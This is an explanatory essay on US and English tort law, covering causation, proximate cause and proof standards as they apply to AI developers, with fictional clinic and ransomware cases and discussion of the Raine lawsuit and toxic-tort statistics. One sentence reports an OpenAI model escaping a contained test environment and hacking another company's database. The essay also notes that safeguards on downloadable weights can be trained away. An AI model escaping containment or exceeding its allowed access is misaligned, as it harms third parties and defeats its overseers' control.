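# Causal distance and the liability of AI developers for downstream harm

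## From a developer's choice to a distant injury

Tort law is the part of private law that lets an injured person sue for compensation. It covers car crashes and botched operations, and it applies by default to new technologies, including artificial intelligence, before any legislature has dealt with them. In the United States, judges make most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence, or liability for carelessness, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

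A developer's carelessness rarely injures anyone directly. One company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a product on it a year later, a hospital or a bank uses that product, and someone gets hurt. Lawyers loosely call such an injury "remote" from the developer, but the word covers several unrelated things that courts deal with under separate headings. Telling them apart requires knowing how the developer's choice leads to the injury and what the injured person has to prove.

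### The chain from training to injury

An AI model of this kind is a very large array of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Ramakrishnan describes how the weights start at roughly random values and a learning algorithm then repeatedly feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly. At this stage the model can only predict text. Further training, such as fine-tuning (training on chosen examples), adds useful skills and discourages harmful behaviour. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, there is usually no line of code that a plaintiff could point to as the mistake if the finished model gives bad advice.

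Developers test their models before release, but the tests are incomplete because a little extra fine-tuning or added software can make a model much better at a task. People may therefore discover the most effective ways to draw out a dangerous ability only after the model has been released.

The developer also decides how to let others use the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or an API, which lets one company's software call another's. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, verify customers' identities, correct faults and cut off customers' access. It can do this even for the customised copies that other companies make through the API. The protection is far from perfect. Ramakrishnan quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

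When a developer makes a model's weights downloadable, anyone can copy them, and anyone with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. The developer cannot take back, monitor or repair what it has published. Publication also has benefits, such as allowing outside researchers to inspect the weights for safety problems. Some developers choose a middle course called structured access, in which different groups get different degrees of access. Anthropic, for example, released one powerful recent model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

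Some injuries skip the rest of the chain. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database, with no customer in between. Usually, though, other companies come next. An integrator adapts the model or builds it into a product, and a deployer puts that product to use on or for other people. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes what each of them typically knows. Together with Ramakrishnan's account of release, it gives roughly this division:

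| Party | Controls | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, hosted access | Training, tests, safeguards, each customer's access | Its own design and test results; requests and usage patterns, if it monitors them |
| Developer, downloadable weights | Training, tests and the decision to publish | Its own design and test results; very little of later use |
| Integrator | Choice of model, fine-tuning, the product around it | Its own changes; little of the original training or of later use |
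| Deployer | Where and how people use the product, and who checks it | Actual use, outputs and complaints; little of the training |
| User | The request, and what to do with the answer | The output in front of them |
| Victim | Often nothing | The injury, and sometimes no sign that AI played a part |

BSA, a software industry group, says that developers "generally lack information" about how other companies deploy their tools. This claim needs some care because BSA wants legislators to give each company only the duties that fit its role. The claim fits developers that release downloadable weights well, but a developer that hosts its model can monitor requests as they arrive. Its ignorance is therefore partly a choice, even if it never sees a patient's chart or learns what a doctor did with an answer. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), which borrows from the law on component suppliers,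 proposes that courts weigh facts like these: who had the expertise, when a precaution would have been most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use.

### Two running cases

In the clinic case, a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells hosted access to it. For patients with weak kidneys, the model sometimes recommends several times the safe dose of a common drug. Before release, the developer skipped a set of medical tests that careful competitors run. An integrator fine-tunes the model on prescribing records and sells the result as a dosing assistant, after testing it mostly on records of patients with healthy kidneys. A clinic buys the assistant and tells its doctors to check every recommendation. Fourteen months after the model's release, a busy doctor accepts a recommendation without checking it, and the overdose leaves the patient with a permanent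 injury.

Records identify every company in that chain and the exact version of the model, and nobody meant any harm. It is still uncertain whether the skipped tests would have exposed the fault, whether the fine-tuning made it worse, and whether a doctor who checked would have noticed.

In the ransomware case, a criminal, with an AI model's help, finds a weakness in a hospital's network and writes ransomware, software that locks the victim's files until the victim pays. The hospital had put off a security update that would have fixed the weakness. The attack takes down its records and laboratory systems for two days. During the outage a patient arrives with a severe infection, the test results come hours late, and the patient dies. Prompt treatment would have improved the patient's chance of survival but not guaranteed it.

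The police never find the criminal. Investigators conclude from the code that the criminal used an AI model, but they cannot tell which one. Several hosted and downloadable models could have been used, and copies of the downloadable ones circulate with their safeguards removed. At least one of the developers released its model without testing for this kind of misuse.

Both cases are fictional, but people have used AI models to commit crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that a hacker used Anthropic's model Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

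### What a plaintiff has to prove

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out the elements of negligence. The defendant must have owed a duty of care, which in most cases nobody disputes, because modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. The breach must be a factual cause of the harm, which normally means a but-for cause, so that the harm would not have happened without it. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the harm was not too remote or unforeseeable to justify holding the defendant responsible. Finally, the injury must be of a kind that courts compensate, typically bodily harm or property damage. Lost profits alone usually do not qualify.

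The plaintiff has to prove these elements by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that each must be more likely than not. The rule is ordinarily all or nothing. A plaintiff who persuades the jury that the breach was 51 percent likely to have caused the harm can recover the whole loss, and one who gets to 49 percent recovers nothing.

Product liability focuses on what the company sold rather than on how the company behaved. The plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect, such as a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this regime, which is often called strict, as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like rules that varies considerably from state to state. It is also uncertain whether AI models count as products.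 Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and even a ruling that models are products would leave out many harms that arise without a commercial sale, such as those from stolen weights or from a model that the developer uses only internally.

Strict liability in the full sense means liability without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues find that courts hesitate to add to the list. A plaintiff who can use strict liability does not have to prove breach but must still prove causation, so it does little on its own for someone whose difficulty is the causal distance between the developer's choice and the injury.

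English law uses much the same concepts. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing law can largely handle harm from AI. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce thought that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

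### Five kinds of distance

The number of steps between an act and an injury has little legal force by itself. Someone who posts a bomb is liable for the explosion however many sorters and drivers handle the parcel; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* records the maxim that no harm is too remote if intended. Extra steps do raise more questions of factual cause, since the plaintiff has to show that each link depended on the one before. If three independent links are each 75 percent likely, the whole chain is only about 42 percent likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Judges usually instruct jurors element by element and do not ask them to multiply, but a defence lawyer can make the same point in plain words.

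Long causal chains also make judges uneasy about where responsibility should stop. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* gives the example of a driver who dents a surgeon's car, so that the surgeon reaches the hospital late and a patient dies in the care of someone less experienced. The dent is a but-for cause of the poorer care, but few people would hold the driver liable for the death. The economist Robert Cooter described this pattern in 1987, according to a page on FindLaw, when he called legal causation a "decaying transitive relation". Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, instead traces backwards from the injury and argues that a chain breaks when the nearer causes are enough to absorb the responsibility, however long the chain behind them is. This fits the posted bomb better than a theory of decay does, because the postal workers who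 handle the bomb are innocent and so absorb none of the responsibility.

Another person's free choice does not relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability unless it counts as a superseding cause. In *Wagner v. International Railway Co.* (1921), a passenger fell from a crowded railway car whose doors the conductor had left open. His cousin walked 445 feet along a dark trestle to look for him, missed his footing and fell too. The company argued that the cousin's deliberate decision to search broke the chain of causation. New York's highest court disagreed, reasoning that "danger invites rescue", and ordered a new trial. A North Carolina court reached the opposite result in *Al-Hourani v. Ashley* (1997), although the chain was much shorter. A fuel seller allegedly broke safety rules by putting gasoline in an antifreeze container, and two men used the gasoline to burn someone. The court dismissed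 the claim because the seller could not reasonably have foreseen the crime and the container rules existed to prevent accidents in storage.

Whether a later choice breaks the causal chain therefore depends largely on the kind of choice it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the later person must act voluntarily, independently of any motive that the defendant supplied, and with serious fault, which usually means intention and sometimes recklessness, but not mere negligence. The careless doctor in the clinic case and the criminal in the ransomware case thus raise quite different problems for a developer's defence. The answer varies even for deliberate crime. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the UK taskforce's view that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain, while van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern American trend under which misuse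 cuts off liability only if it was unforeseeable.

An injury can be improbable even when the causal chain is short, as in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards pushed a man aboard a moving train, and he dropped a newspaper-wrapped parcel of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case. Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to someone standing so far away, so the guards had done her no wrong. He treated this as a question of duty, while Judge Andrews, dissenting, treated it as one of proximate cause and admitted that drawing the line was "practical politics". Choi expects courts to split the same way over AI. Some may find no duty to unforeseeable distant victims, and others may address foreseeability through proximate cause.

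A defendant can be liable for an improbable harm. Someone who injures a person with an unusually fragile skull is liable for the full damage because the fragility existed beforehand, but an extraordinary coincidence that occurs afterwards usually does relieve the defendant. Scale complicates the matter for AI, because whether an injury looks improbable depends on whether one considers a single patient or all of them. A fault that appears once in ten million requests is very unlikely to hurt any given patient, but over a billion requests it will appear about a hundred times.

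Elapsed time matters less than the word "proximate" suggests. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, prefers the term "scope of liability", partly because courts often hold defendants liable even when their acts were not the closest to the injury in space or time. Closeness is also not enough to create liability. Judge Perezous rejected a claim against a driver who had been in the "wrong place at the wrong time" when two other cars collided head-on, writing that "mere temporal or geographical proximity do not a causal connection make". Choi does list the passage of enough time among the things that can break a causal chain. More often, delay raises other questions, such as whether the deadline for suing has passed and whether the evidence survives. Delay can even count against the developer of a hosted model. During the fourteen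 months in the clinic case, the developer could have found and corrected the fault, whereas a developer of downloadable weights could not have corrected copies already in circulation.

Doubt about the source is a problem of proof, and it can defeat a claim even when every other link is short. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Suppose the evidence in the ransomware case leaves four models, each equally likely to be the source. The probability that any one developer's model was used is then 25 percent, well under the ordinary threshold of proof, even if all four developers were careless and the criminal typed the request an hour before the attack.

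## Proving that the developer's carelessness made the difference

In the clinic case, everyone knows whose model recommended the overdose. The patient still has to prove that the developer's carelessness made a difference, which is harder than proving that the model made a difference.

### But-for causation and its exceptions

The but-for test is the ordinary test of factual cause under section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Jurors apply it by imagining the same events without the defendant's wrongful act and deciding whether the plaintiff would still have been injured. Nobody can observe those imagined events. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, concludes that all evidence of factual cause is circumstantial, even when a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. In that case, the inference is so strong that no one questions it.

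The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough to do the harm. In the textbook example, two careless people light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither is a but-for cause, and applied strictly, the test would make neither person liable. Courts reject that result, and Section 27 of the Restatement provides a narrow exception. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

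An older and looser solution is the "substantial factor" test, under which jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct contributed substantially to the harm. Judges developed it for cases like the fires, but it spread to ordinary ones, and states now mean different things by it. In Connecticut it generally includes but-for causation, as Judge Guido Calabresi explained in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. In most cases the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The third Restatement dropped the phrase because it had caused so much confusion.

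Richard Wright, a law professor, offered a more exact alternative in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the result. One fire, dry timber and a steady wind were enough to burn the house. Without that fire, the rest of the set would not have been enough, so the fire is a cause, and the same is true of the other fire. Courts rarely use Wright's test by name, but it explains why both fires are causes without making an exception for them.

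### The careless part of the conduct

The developer's release of its model was a but-for cause of the patient's overdose, since the integrator built its assistant on that model. This does not establish liability, because releasing a model is not careless in itself; the developer was careless to release it without the medical tests. The patient must show that the careless part of the conduct, not the conduct as a whole, made the difference. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation, though "careless-aspect causation" is a plainer name. Calabresi gives the example of a speeding car in a crash. The car was obviously involved, but the crash might have happened even at a lawful speed.

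The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will protect AI developers from many deserving claims. As Ramakrishnan reports the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A negligence plaintiff must prove that the breach caused the injury, and proof that the model caused it is not enough.
2. The breach will often be an omission, such as a failure to run further safety tests before release.
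3. The plaintiff must therefore show that with those tests the developer would have held the model back, or would have added a safeguard that prevented this particular output.
4. AI models are opaque, so nobody can trace the causal chain through the inner workings of the system.
5. The plaintiff will therefore struggle to connect the missing tests with the injury, even after proving that the developer was careless.

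Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability. His earlier essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortcomings of current law. Many tort scholars see the same problem, though they don't necessarily favor strict liability. According to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog, the opacity of AI has led them to conclude that negligence will ordinarily be infeasible to prove.

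The fourth step matters less than it seems to. The patient needs to know whether the skipped tests would have revealed the dangerous dose, not why the weights produced it. An expert who obtains the same version of the model can find out by running those tests now, whereas nobody can replay a car crash. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about human error, which courts judge every day without explaining what happened in the brain. But rerunning tests suits faults that recur. It helps much less with a harmful conversation that developed over months, and it cannot show what a developer would have done with a bad test result.

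The plaintiff can also avoid much of the difficulty by arguing that the release itself was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks the same reasoning could apply to a developer that releases a model despite an unreasonable remaining risk. The jury would then only have to consider what would have happened without that model. But breach would be harder to prove, because a general-purpose model has many benefits to weigh against one dosing fault.

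### How courts have eased the proof

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that judges have relaxed the ordinary burden of proof for this kind of problem before. One example is the "heeding presumption." If a company sells a drug without warning of a side effect, an injured patient would normally have to prove that she would have read a warning and acted on it, which few people can prove. Some courts presume that she would have, unless the company produces evidence that she would have taken the drug anyway. Abraham gives a reason for relaxing the burden that applies to any mass-produced product. A missing warning may injure a steady fraction of customers, but if no individual can show that she belongs to that fraction, the company never pays and has no reason to improve.

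*Zuchowicz* is the most famous example, and its facts resemble those of the clinic case. In February 1989 a Navy hospital pharmacy in Connecticut told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the maximum recommended dose. She did so for a month and then took 800 milligrams a day for about two more. That October, doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease so rare that a national registry recorded only 197 cases from the mid-1980s until 1992. She died at the end of 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was careless but denied that it had caused the disease, which no one had previously linked to Danocrine. Too few women had taken so high a dose to compare their rate of disease with that of others.

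Calabresi divided but-for causation into two questions. The first was whether Danocrine had caused the disease. The trial judge could rely on a lung specialist who had ruled out the other known drug-related causes and found the timing typical of drug-induced illness. The second, harder question was whether the overdose had caused the disease, as distinct from the drug at its proper dose. Calabresi answered it with a general rule. If an act was negligent because it increased the chance of a particular type of accident, and an accident of that type then happened, a judge or jury may find that the negligence caused it, and the defendant must then bring evidence to the contrary. The court upheld an award of just over $1 million.

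An early example of the rule is *Reynolds v. Texas & Pacific Railway* (1885), in which railway staff hurried passengers down an unlit staircase at two in the morning and a woman fell. The railway objected that she might have fallen in daylight, but Louisiana's Supreme Court found for her because the darkness had greatly multiplied the chance of an accident.

Ramakrishnan finds the same tendency well beyond drug cases. According to a comment on section 28 of the Restatement, many courts are lenient about proof of causation when the defendant clearly did wrong, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor whom the crew had last seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor may well have drowned long before anyone noticed his absence, but the appeals court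 held the shipowner liable in full. Juries also often return a general verdict, a single answer on liability as a whole, so strong evidence of carelessness can lead them to find a defendant liable even when the evidence of causation is weak.

### Limits of the leniency

Most of these rules only get a plaintiff to the jury. Abraham reads the case more narrowly than Calabresi's wording might suggest. On his reading, the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff, whose evidence is enough for the time being but can become insufficient once the defendant offers evidence. This happened in *Williams v. Utica College* (2006), where a student was assaulted in a dormitory with poor security. The evidence showed that residents had committed a number of earlier assaults, and better locks do not keep residents out. The student lost without a trial, in an opinion by Calabresi. An AI developer would look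 for similar evidence in the integrator's fine-tuning records or in the clinic's habits.

The causal-link rule is also strongest where the carelessness greatly increases one particular risk. Unlit stairs make falls much more likely, but speeding makes many kinds of accident slightly more likely, so Abraham considers it poor evidence of what caused any one of them. Careless testing of a general-purpose model often looks more like speeding. The clinic patient has a stronger case than most, because the developer skipped a specific set of medical tests and the injury was medical.

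Causation is also hard to prove when the missing precaution was meant to prevent a catastrophe. A small increase in risk can be negligent if the possible harm is enormous and the precaution is inexpensive, but Abraham points out that negligence of this type is weak evidence of causation. Suppose that a missing safeguard raises the yearly chance of a devastating cyberattack from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. Leaving it out may be indefensible, but if the attack happens, there is only about a one-in-six chance that the safeguard would have prevented it (0.2 ÷ 1.2). That falls well short of "more likely than not", even if courts are lenient in close cases.

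Missing tests have a particular weakness as evidence, because skipping a test leaves the developer uninformed about a danger but does not increase it. Abraham criticises *Zuchowicz* on similar grounds. Regulators had approved Danocrine only up to 800 milligrams, but the court did not know whether a higher dose made lung disease more likely or merely added no benefit, so the evidence established only "a risk that there was an increased risk". His informal impression is that many torts scholars are sceptical of the decision. A claim about what a set of AI tests would have found will also almost certainly need expert evidence, whereas judges know without an expert that people fall in the dark.

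*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be a better precedent for skipped tests. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. California's Supreme Court put the burden of disproving causation on the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that skips a test likewise leaves the plaintiff without the evidence the test would have produced. But in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the same court refused to shift the burden and ruled against a delivery worker whom unidentified men had assaulted at a poorly guarded apartment complex. That ruling is discouraging for the family in the ransomware case, where the immediate wrongdoer is also an unidentified criminal.

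### The clinic case in numbers

Suppose the skipped tests would have exposed the dosing fault with probability 0.8. Having found it, the developer would have fixed it with probability 0.8, and the integrator's fine-tuning would then have preserved the fix with probability 0.7. The probability that careful testing would have spared the patient is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448,

or about 45 percent. The claim fails, although every step is likelier than not.

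This multiplication is exact if each figure is the probability of success given that the previous steps succeeded. If three experts had estimated the figures separately, multiplying them would assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at the others. That is doubtful here, since a gross error may be both easy to find and easy to fix. Without any assumption about how the steps relate, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It is 0.3 if the three failures never coincide (1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3), and 0.7 if they coincide as much as possible.

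A good lawyer for the patient would also argue that the calculation should count the harm a warning could have prevented. There is a 16 percent chance that the developer would have found the fault without fixing it (0.8 × 0.2). If in half of those cases it would have warned the integrator, and the warning would have kept the fault out of the product, the total rises to about 53 percent and the patient wins.

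She might also remove the middle figure. In the English case *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords accepted that a doctor who carelessly fails to attend a patient cannot escape liability by saying that she would have carelessly withheld the treatment anyway. By the same logic, if the developer could have fixed the fault and it would have been careless not to, the court should assume it would have done so. That leaves 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent.

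The integrator's figure of 0.7 can also be disputed. The integrator tested mostly on records of patients with healthy kidneys. If its training records were also mostly from such patients, the fine-tuning might have taught the assistant the same dosing error on its own. The developer's fault and the fine-tuning would then resemble the two fires, and the patient could invoke section 27. If the fine-tuning would only have undone the developer's fix, the overdose would have happened anyway and the developer keeps its defence.

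Judges have reasons for keeping such arithmetic away from jurors. Nobody has reliable figures for what a company would have done, and any figure depends on the comparison group chosen, which Abraham calls the reference-class problem. The 0.8 for detection might describe all medical errors, or dosing errors, or dosing errors in patients with weak kidneys, and the law has no general principle for choosing among them. Judges also remember *People v. Collins* (1968), in which a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for features of a couple's appearance to argue that they must be the robbers. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the prosecutor had proved neither the figures nor their independence.

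Jurors tend to judge whether an account is coherent. In experiments with mock juries, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that people organise evidence into stories and choose the verdict that fits the best story. That probably helps the clinic patient, because three plausible steps make a plausible story even when the probability that all three occurred is below one half.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

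A developer can also concede its carelessness and argue that the victim would have been harmed anyway. Suppose that investigators in the ransomware case did identify the model. Its developer could reply that if the model had refused, the criminal would have turned to a downloadable one with its safeguards removed and got the same answer. If the jury believes this, the but-for test favours the developer. It would favour every other developer too, and the defence gets stronger as the industry gets more careless.

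Wright's test leads to a different result, because it counts only conditions that actually existed. The criminal used this model and never consulted the other. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and the standard example is a man who is shot dead just before he drinks a cup of poisoned tea. The gunman caused the death, although the man was about to die anyway. A court that treats the substitute model like the poisoned tea will reject the defence. A court that applies but-for causation strictly will ask how certain the substitution was, which depends on whether the other model was capable enough and whether the criminal would have persisted after a refusal. Ramakrishnan frames the issue the second way, asking whether the model enabled an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

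Prior illness raises a similar question, which is already before a California court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 instances of their son mentioning suicide, and that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times.

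In the answer it filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Raine had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform.

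The earlier illness defeats factual cause only if Raine would have died at the same time regardless of what ChatGPT told him. If the illness made him more vulnerable, it and the chatbot could both be but-for causes, and as with the fragile skull, a defendant has to take the victim as he was. The other AI platform resembles the substitute model, except that Raine actually used it, according to OpenAI. How much this helps OpenAI depends on what the parents can prove. Another source might have replaced ChatGPT's information, but it would not obviously have replaced the months of conversation in which, the parents allege, the chatbot validated his plans.

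The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence against a heeding presumption, since they suggest that one more warning would have changed nothing. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a safer design would have ended those conversations or brought in another person. OpenAI also states in its answer that the model had passed its pre-release tests, including tests on users' mental health. If so, parents who complain of too little testing have to show that better tests would have caught what those tests missed.

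OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. PC Gamer quotes the company's claim that this misuse caused or contributed to his injuries "in whole or in part", and Gizmodo lists rules he allegedly broke, such as the bans on use without parental permission and on bypassing safety measures. The misuse argument concerns foreseeability, shared fault and whether suicide counts as a later free act more than it concerns factual cause. The phrase "in part" is also consistent with ChatGPT having been one cause among several.

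The jury may at least know exactly what each side of the conversation said. OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts to the court under seal, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), and the family later chose to keep only part of them confidential. Few negligence cases have so complete a record, but even a full transcript does not show what Raine would have done if the answers had been different.

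### The social-media verdicts

A Los Angeles jury decided a comparable question in March 2026. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. PBS reported that her lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) put the award at $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

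The jurors had to consider careless-aspect causation because the question concerned the companies' negligence and not simply their platforms. They did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause of her illness. That is useful to plaintiffs like the Raines, who are suing in the same state over a death with several possible causes. But it is one jury's finding about one person and does not bind other courts.

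The verdict also bears on Ramakrishnan's point about general verdicts. A judge can separate carelessness from causation by giving the jury a distinct question on each, as happened here, and a defendant with a strong causation defence will usually want that. The separate questions made no visible difference in this trial. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question and two with the defence on every question. This is what we would expect if jurors who find a company careless rarely go on to reject causation.

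The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child-safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. The state brought that case, so it offers little guidance on how one injured person proves what caused her illness.

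## What toxic-tort law does with statistical evidence

The patient in the clinic case can point to one recommendation and one overdose. Many people who blame an AI system for an injury have nothing so definite. Depression and suicide existed long before chatbots, and when either follows months of conversation with a chatbot, nothing about the illness or death itself shows what caused it. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in toxic torts, which are claims that a drug, chemical or other substance caused a disease. Plaintiffs in these cases often rely on rates of disease in large groups, and judges have developed fairly strict rules about what those rates prove about one member of the group.

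### General and specific causation

Toxic-tort lawyers distinguish two kinds of factual causation. General causation means that the substance can cause the disease, and specific causation means that it caused this plaintiff's disease.

The veterans who sued over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam, blamed its dioxin for their cancers and for birth defects in their children. In 1984 seven chemical companies settled for $180 million, and Judge Jack Weinstein approved the settlement largely because he doubted that the veterans could win at trial. The studies then available did not establish that dioxin had caused such illnesses in soldiers. Even if they had, a veteran with cancer would still have had to show that dioxin caused his own case, since men who never went to Vietnam also get cancer. Weinstein imagined a product that raised the number of cancers in a large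 population from an expected 1,000 to 1,100. Each patient could then show only a 9 percent chance (100 ÷ 1,100) that the product had caused his or her cancer.

Ten years later a federal appeals court turned this reasoning into a numerical threshold. About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, between 1957 and 1982. Two children born with limb defects sued its maker. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Judge Kozinski (1995) accepted that statistics can prove causation even when nobody understands the mechanism. If 50 people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, the food was probably bad. But limb defects occur in about one birth in a thousand without the drug, so the children had to show a rate above two in a thousand among mothers who took it. None of their statistical experts estimated a rate that high. Most of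 the experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects, which is general causation, and the children lost without a trial.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the same result in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case. Justice Owen wrote that the evidence was legally insufficient to show that the drug had caused Kelly Havner's birth defect. She added that a doubled risk was not a litmus test, since a high figure can be misleading and a low one can hide a real effect. Later Texas judges have nonetheless applied the threshold firmly. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), a case about the painkiller Vioxx, Justice Hecht required a statistically significant doubling of risk, a plaintiff similar to the people studied, and evidence that excluded other plausible causes. He described the doubling as a requirement for general causation too. Even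 the defence lawyer who writes the blog Tortini thinks this went too far, and he is right, because a substance that raises a risk by 40 percent plainly can cause the harm.

Brian Milward's two appeals show how a plaintiff can win on general causation and still lose the case. Milward, a refrigeration technician, worked with products containing benzene for some thirty years and developed a very rare leukaemia. His first expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, had no decisive study of that leukaemia, and estimated that such a study would need hundreds of thousands of highly exposed workers. Smith instead combined evidence that benzene was known to cause the broader family of leukaemias, that it damaged chromosomes in the relevant way, and that exposed workers in a Chinese study had a 40 percent higher risk of this type. Chief Judge Lynch (2011) held in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group,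 Inc* that a jury could hear this opinion, because scientists often reason from the whole body of evidence and no single part has to be conclusive.

Five years later Milward lost on specific causation. An expert had estimated his lifetime exposure at 25.6 ppm-years (parts per million multiplied by years of work). One study had found a raised risk above 8 ppm-years and another had found none below 40, so whether his exposure was high enough to matter depended on which study was right, and his medical expert declined to compare them. She also tried to rule out other causes, but 70 to 80 percent of cases of this leukaemia have no known cause, so excluding smoking and obesity left most of the alternatives open, as Chief Judge Howard explained in *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corporation* (2016). A person who blames a chatbot for depression will face the same argument.

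### Why courts ask for a relative risk above 2

Relative risk (RR) is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose that in one year 10 in every 100,000 people who do not use a certain chatbot suffer a particular psychiatric crisis, against 14 in every 100,000 users. The relative risk is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.4. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 10 of the 14 users would have had the crisis anyway, and the chatbot accounts for the other 4. The probability that it caused the crisis of a user picked at random from the 14 is therefore

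(14 − 10) ÷ 14 = 0.286,

or about 29 percent. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the unexposed rate gives the general formula:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

The result exceeds 50 percent when the relative risk exceeds 2, which is why courts use 2 as their threshold. In the example, all 14 users lose their cases, although the chatbot harmed about 4 of them.

The threshold also has odd effects on the company. If its product adds 9 cases to the 10 that would have occurred anyway, it pays nothing, but if it adds 11, it pays for all 21. Kozinski conceded in a footnote that his rule would produce "unjust results" and that a looser one would be unfair in the opposite direction, and he left the choice to the states.

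English judges have not settled whether a doubled risk proves causation in an ordinary case. The UK Supreme Court discussed the question in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), where asbestos at work had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, by only 18 percent. That makes the probability of causation about 15 percent, but her family still won because English law had already made an exception for mesothelioma in *Fairchild*. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, point out that the judges disagreed about the doubled-risk test but did not reject it, so lawyers still refer to it.

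### Cases the formula misses

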